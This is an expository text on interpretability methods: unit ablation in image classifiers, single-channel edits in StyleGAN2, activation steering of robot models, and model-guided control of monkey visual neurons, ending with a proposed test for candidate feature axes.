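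Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides what a unit does. In a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, they removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. A loss of 23 points on one class out of 365 lowers the overall figure by 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50%. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy for at least one class by over 10%.

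With so many classes, the worst-hit one will lose some accuracy by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore rotated the activation space at random, removed one of the new coordinates, and rotated back. The worst-hit class usually lost less accuracy than when they removed a unit. The two groups' results are compatible because a unit's selectivity predicted damage to particular classes but not to overall accuracy.

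How much a single unit matters also depends on training. When Zhou and colleagues trained a network with dropout, randomly switching off half of the layer's units during training, information about each class spread across the units. Removing any one unit then did much less harm, and fewer units matched a nameable concept. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) raises a related objection to all these studies. If several units carry the same information, removing one may change nothing. Removing a unit from a trained network also can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units.

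### Removing groups

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed groups of units from the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 kinds of place. For each class, they ranked the layer's 512 units by how much removing each one lowered accuracy on the training images, then tested the network on new images with groups of those units removed. The table shows the results for ski resorts. The middle column is accuracy at telling ski resorts from everything else, where guessing gives 50%.

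| Units in the layer | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Without the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing four units, labeled snow, mountain, house and tree, lowered ski-resort accuracy to 64.0%. For the other classes, removing each class's top 20 units lowered accuracy to an average of 53.0%. This is good evidence that the network recognizes a scene from a small set of units with sensible labels, but it concerns categories rather than graded properties such as viewpoint.

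Recognition depends on more units in some newer networks. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that, in the vision encoder of InstructBLIP, a model that describes images, impairing recognition of dogs required masking 20,000 of 239,616 units, about 8%. Other objects required up to 26%. These percentages are for the whole encoder instead of one layer, so they aren't directly comparable with Bau's. The number of units also depends on how they are chosen. Melander and colleagues found that when they chose channels by contribution instead of activation, they could disable a class in ResNet-50 by removing fewer channels, with less harm to other classes.

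The directions that sparse autoencoders find aren't necessarily more influential individually. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight selected features of an aircraft classifier one at a time. This lowered the score for the correct aircraft by an average of 0.098 but never changed the predicted class. Suppressing random features had almost no effect on the score. In a video model, *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that removing the top 50 features of a standard autoencoder lowered accuracy from 19.1% to 16.3%. With an autoencoder trained to keep its features steady from frame to frame, removing ten lowered it from 20.2% to 10.9%. Both autoencoders were applied to the same video model, so the difference reflects how each one divided up the activations.

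### Single channels that work as sliders

Image generators provide the clearest cases of one unit controlling a graded property. A generator turns random numbers into a picture, so researchers can change a unit and see how the picture changes. Bau and colleagues removed the 20 units most specific to trees from a generator of church scenes, which reduced the area of trees by 53.3% and left the buildings intact. They could also add doors by forcing 20 door units on, but only in plausible places, never in the sky. Almost half the tree area remained after the removal, so other units must also have helped draw trees.

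Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, changed one channel at a time in StyleGAN2, which generates realistic faces. Each "style" channel is a single number that scales one feature map across the whole picture. Of the 6,048 channels that control feature maps, 1,871 mainly affected one region, such as the hair or mouth. Raising or lowering a channel changed the picture gradually. For 16 of 26 facial attributes, including smiling, lipstick and grey hair, Wu and colleagues found at least one channel that changed the attribute without obvious side effects.

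The same channel ranked first in the searches for black hair and blond hair. It evidently encodes hair colour as a single axis, with black at one end and blond at the other.

For age, however, Wu and colleagues found no single "young" channel, although they found separate channels for wrinkles, grey hair and eyeglasses, which all correlate with age in the photographs. Making a face look older requires changing several channels together, none of which would be labelled "age".

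### Side effects

The earlier two-unit example shows why it matters how many units an edit changes. Unit 1 responds as 0.8v + 0.6a and unit 2 as −0.6v + 0.8a, where v is viewpoint and a is age. Suppose that we want to raise age by 1:

| Edit | Change in age | Change in viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Raise unit 1 by 1.67 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Raise unit 2 by 1.25 | 1 | −0.75 |
| Raise unit 1 by 0.6 and unit 2 by 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

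Editing a single unit to change age also turns the head. If age had its own unit, editing that unit would change only age. A fair comparison needs edits that change age by the same amount, as in this table, because a weak edit has small side effects in any direction.

Wu and colleagues made such a comparison in StyleGAN2, testing their single channels against directions from two earlier methods that alter many channels at once. GANSpace finds its directions with principal components, and InterFaceGAN uses a linear classifier. The researchers adjusted each edit until a classifier's score for the target attribute had changed by a set amount, then measured the average change in the scores for 30 other attributes. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, the single channels had smaller side effects at every strength tested. They also changed the person's identity less. GANSpace's direction for grey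 hair aged the rest of the face, and InterFaceGAN's added wrinkles.

Part of InterFaceGAN's trouble may come from editing images along a direction suited to reading a concept rather than changing it. In an earlier example, a concept moved the activations along **s** = (1, 0), lighting moved them along **q** = (0.6, 0.8), and the direction for reading the concept was **w** = (1, −0.75). Moving along **w** until the reading rises by 1 changes the activations by (0.64, −0.48), which equals **s** − 0.6**q**. This strengthens the concept by 1 but also lowers the lighting by 0.6, whereas moving along **s** changes only the concept.

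The comparison is weaker evidence for single units in general than it looks. All three attributes had a good single channel, whereas "young" had none. The two rival methods also worked in earlier spaces of the generator, where one coordinate can affect a whole layer or more. A carefully chosen combination of style channels might have matched or outperformed the single channels, and Wu and colleagues suggest looking for such combinations.

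### Steering a robot

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered robots by fixing every unit in a group at a chosen activation. They labelled each unit by the words its output favoured, then grouped units for concepts such as "fast" and "slow". In simulation, with groups of 10 or 20 units, fixing the "fast" groups made the robot's arm move an average of 28% farther than fixing the "slow" ones. The effect ranged from slightly negative to large, depending on the size of the group and the strength of the edit.

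On a physical arm, raising the "low" group produced the lowest paths, and raising the "slow" group produced the smallest predicted movements. Raising the "high" group, the "fast" group or random units made little difference. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already have represented its normal movement as high and fast. The experiment doesn't show that speed is one axis, because they raised a different group for each word. To show that, they would have to raise and lower the same combination of units and see the arm speed up and slow down.

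A single direction may also be too narrow to capture some concepts. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) argues that continuous properties such as position and viewpoint often trace curves in activation space, which a sparse autoencoder breaks into many short pieces. The study instead used learned features that each cover three dimensions to make a robot reach for a different object from the one in its instruction. Changing how the model represented the object's name took an average of 2.2 of these features, compared with 3.5 single directions for about the same effect. Changing how it represented the visual input took 20.4 instead of 36.3.

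But each of the new features contains three numbers, so these edits changed more numbers than the single directions did (6.5 against 3.5 in the first case, and 61 against 36 in the second). In the second case, the single directions also reproduced more of the intended effect, 97% compared with 85% for the new features. For the arm's target location in a late layer, one single direction recovered 98%. However, the two objects lay at opposite ends of a table, and moving between two points is the task where a straight line is most likely to be enough. Guiding the arm through a series of positions would better test the argument about curves.

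### Driving monkey cells through a planned range

Physiologists can intervene on brain cells by stimulating them electrically. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025), stimulation planned with a model of the cortex changed what two macaques perceived. But stimulation affects many neighbouring cells at once, so it is a poor test of one cell's axis. The alternative is to alter the picture and predict exactly how the cell's firing will change.

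The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) takes this approach. Jacob Prince, Binxu Wang and their colleagues started with network models that predicted monkey cells' responses to photographs about equally well. They used each model to synthesize series of images that should drive a cell through 11 planned firing rates, some far beyond its normal range. The models differed in how precisely their images controlled the cells.

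An earlier test of two models, by Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, shows how the method works:

1. Record the responses of sites in a monkey's face patches to 800 photographs, and fit each site's response as a weighted sum of activations in a network layer.
2. Take ten other photographs. Adjust the pixels of each until the predicted response reaches each of 11 levels, some above and some below the response to the original.
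3. Show these images to the monkey the next day, and correlate the planned responses with the recorded ones.

One model used a standard ResNet-50, and the other used a version trained to resist tiny pixel changes meant to fool it. At the five most reliable sites, the correlation was 0.855 for the resistant version and 0.470 for the standard one. In a second monkey, the correlations were 0.711 and 0.308. The resistant version's images emphasized the contours of faces, while the standard one's changed textures such as hair and fur. Prince and colleagues also made images for which one model predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. Only the resistant version's predictions correlated positively with the responses.

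*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can predict brain responses well but control them poorly. Prediction depends on **w**·**x**, where **x** is the vector of an image's features and **w** is the vector of fitted weights. Control means moving the image along **w**. An error in **w** hardly affects prediction if it lies along a feature that varies little in photographs, but it can ruin control.

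For example, suppose that a cell responds only to contours, with true weights (1, 0) on contour and fine texture. Contour has a standard deviation of 1 in photographs, and fine texture 0.1. A model with weights (1, 2) still predicts the cell's response with a correlation of 0.98. The smallest change to the features that raises the model's prediction by 1 is (0.2, 0.4). This change raises the cell's response by only 0.2, while shifting the texture by four standard deviations. The same model would correctly predict the effect of an image in which another model had changed only the contour. This matches Wang and colleagues' finding that some models whose own images couldn't drive cells could still predict which of the other models' images would.

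In artificial networks too, a fitted axis may predict a unit's responses to new photographs very well and still point partly in the wrong direction. Only testing the unit on images that vary along the axis will expose the error. If the response keeps rising steadily beyond the normal range, that is also evidence against a response that peaks among ordinary images. It doesn't show that the response is flat across the null space, which requires a test like Chang and Tsao's grids.

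### Three moves of equal length

Suppose that someone has found a direction **u** in a face network and believes that it codes viewpoint. To test this, take the activations for a face and make three separate moves of the same length ε:

- **a** + ε**u**, along the candidate axis
- **a** + ε**r**, along a random direction
- **a** + ε**t**, along the known transformation axis, the average movement when real heads turn

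All three directions have length 1, and **t** must come from heads that were not used to find **u**. After each move, the experimenter runs the remaining layers and measures the change in the head angle read from the output. The results below are invented.

| Along **u** | Along **r** | Along **t** | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18° | 1° | 20° | **u** works almost as well as a real turn |
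| 1° | 1° | 20° | **u** may be readable, but it doesn't influence the output |
| 18° | 15° | 20° | almost any disturbance changes the output |
| 1° | 1° | 1° | viewpoint in this layer hardly affects the output |

The third row would look like a success without the random move. The real turn distinguishes the second row, which is evidence against **u** in particular, from the fourth, which is not.

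Random directions are a weak control. In a layer of 512 units, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.04 with the slope **g**. A direction with a similarity of 0.2 would have almost five times the effect of a random one, but only a fifth of the largest possible effect. Most random directions also lead to activations that no image produces. The difference between the activations of two unrelated images, scaled to length ε, is a more demanding control. For removal experiments, *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) gives a good example of a matched control. In a language model, removing nine selected features lowered accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others that were active about as often and as strongly left it at 93.6% on average.

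After matching the change in head angle, one should also measure properties that ought to stay the same, such as identity, because an intervention can affect more than its target. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports that in two robot models, removing features selected for particular events lowered success on other tasks by nearly the same amount. The features influenced behaviour, but not in the specific way their selection suggested.

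Finally, the test needs moves of several sizes in both directions. If **u** is an axis, moving along it by −2ε, −ε, ε and 2ε should turn the head by graded amounts to either side, including for new faces. Experimenters can run the same test on the best single unit. Suppose the output depends on viewpoint along one direction spread evenly over 100 of the 512 units. Moving any one of those units by ε has a tenth of the effect of moving by ε along the whole direction, and only about twice the effect of a typical random move of the same size. An experimenter who tested the units one at a time could easily conclude that the layer had nothing to do with viewpoint.
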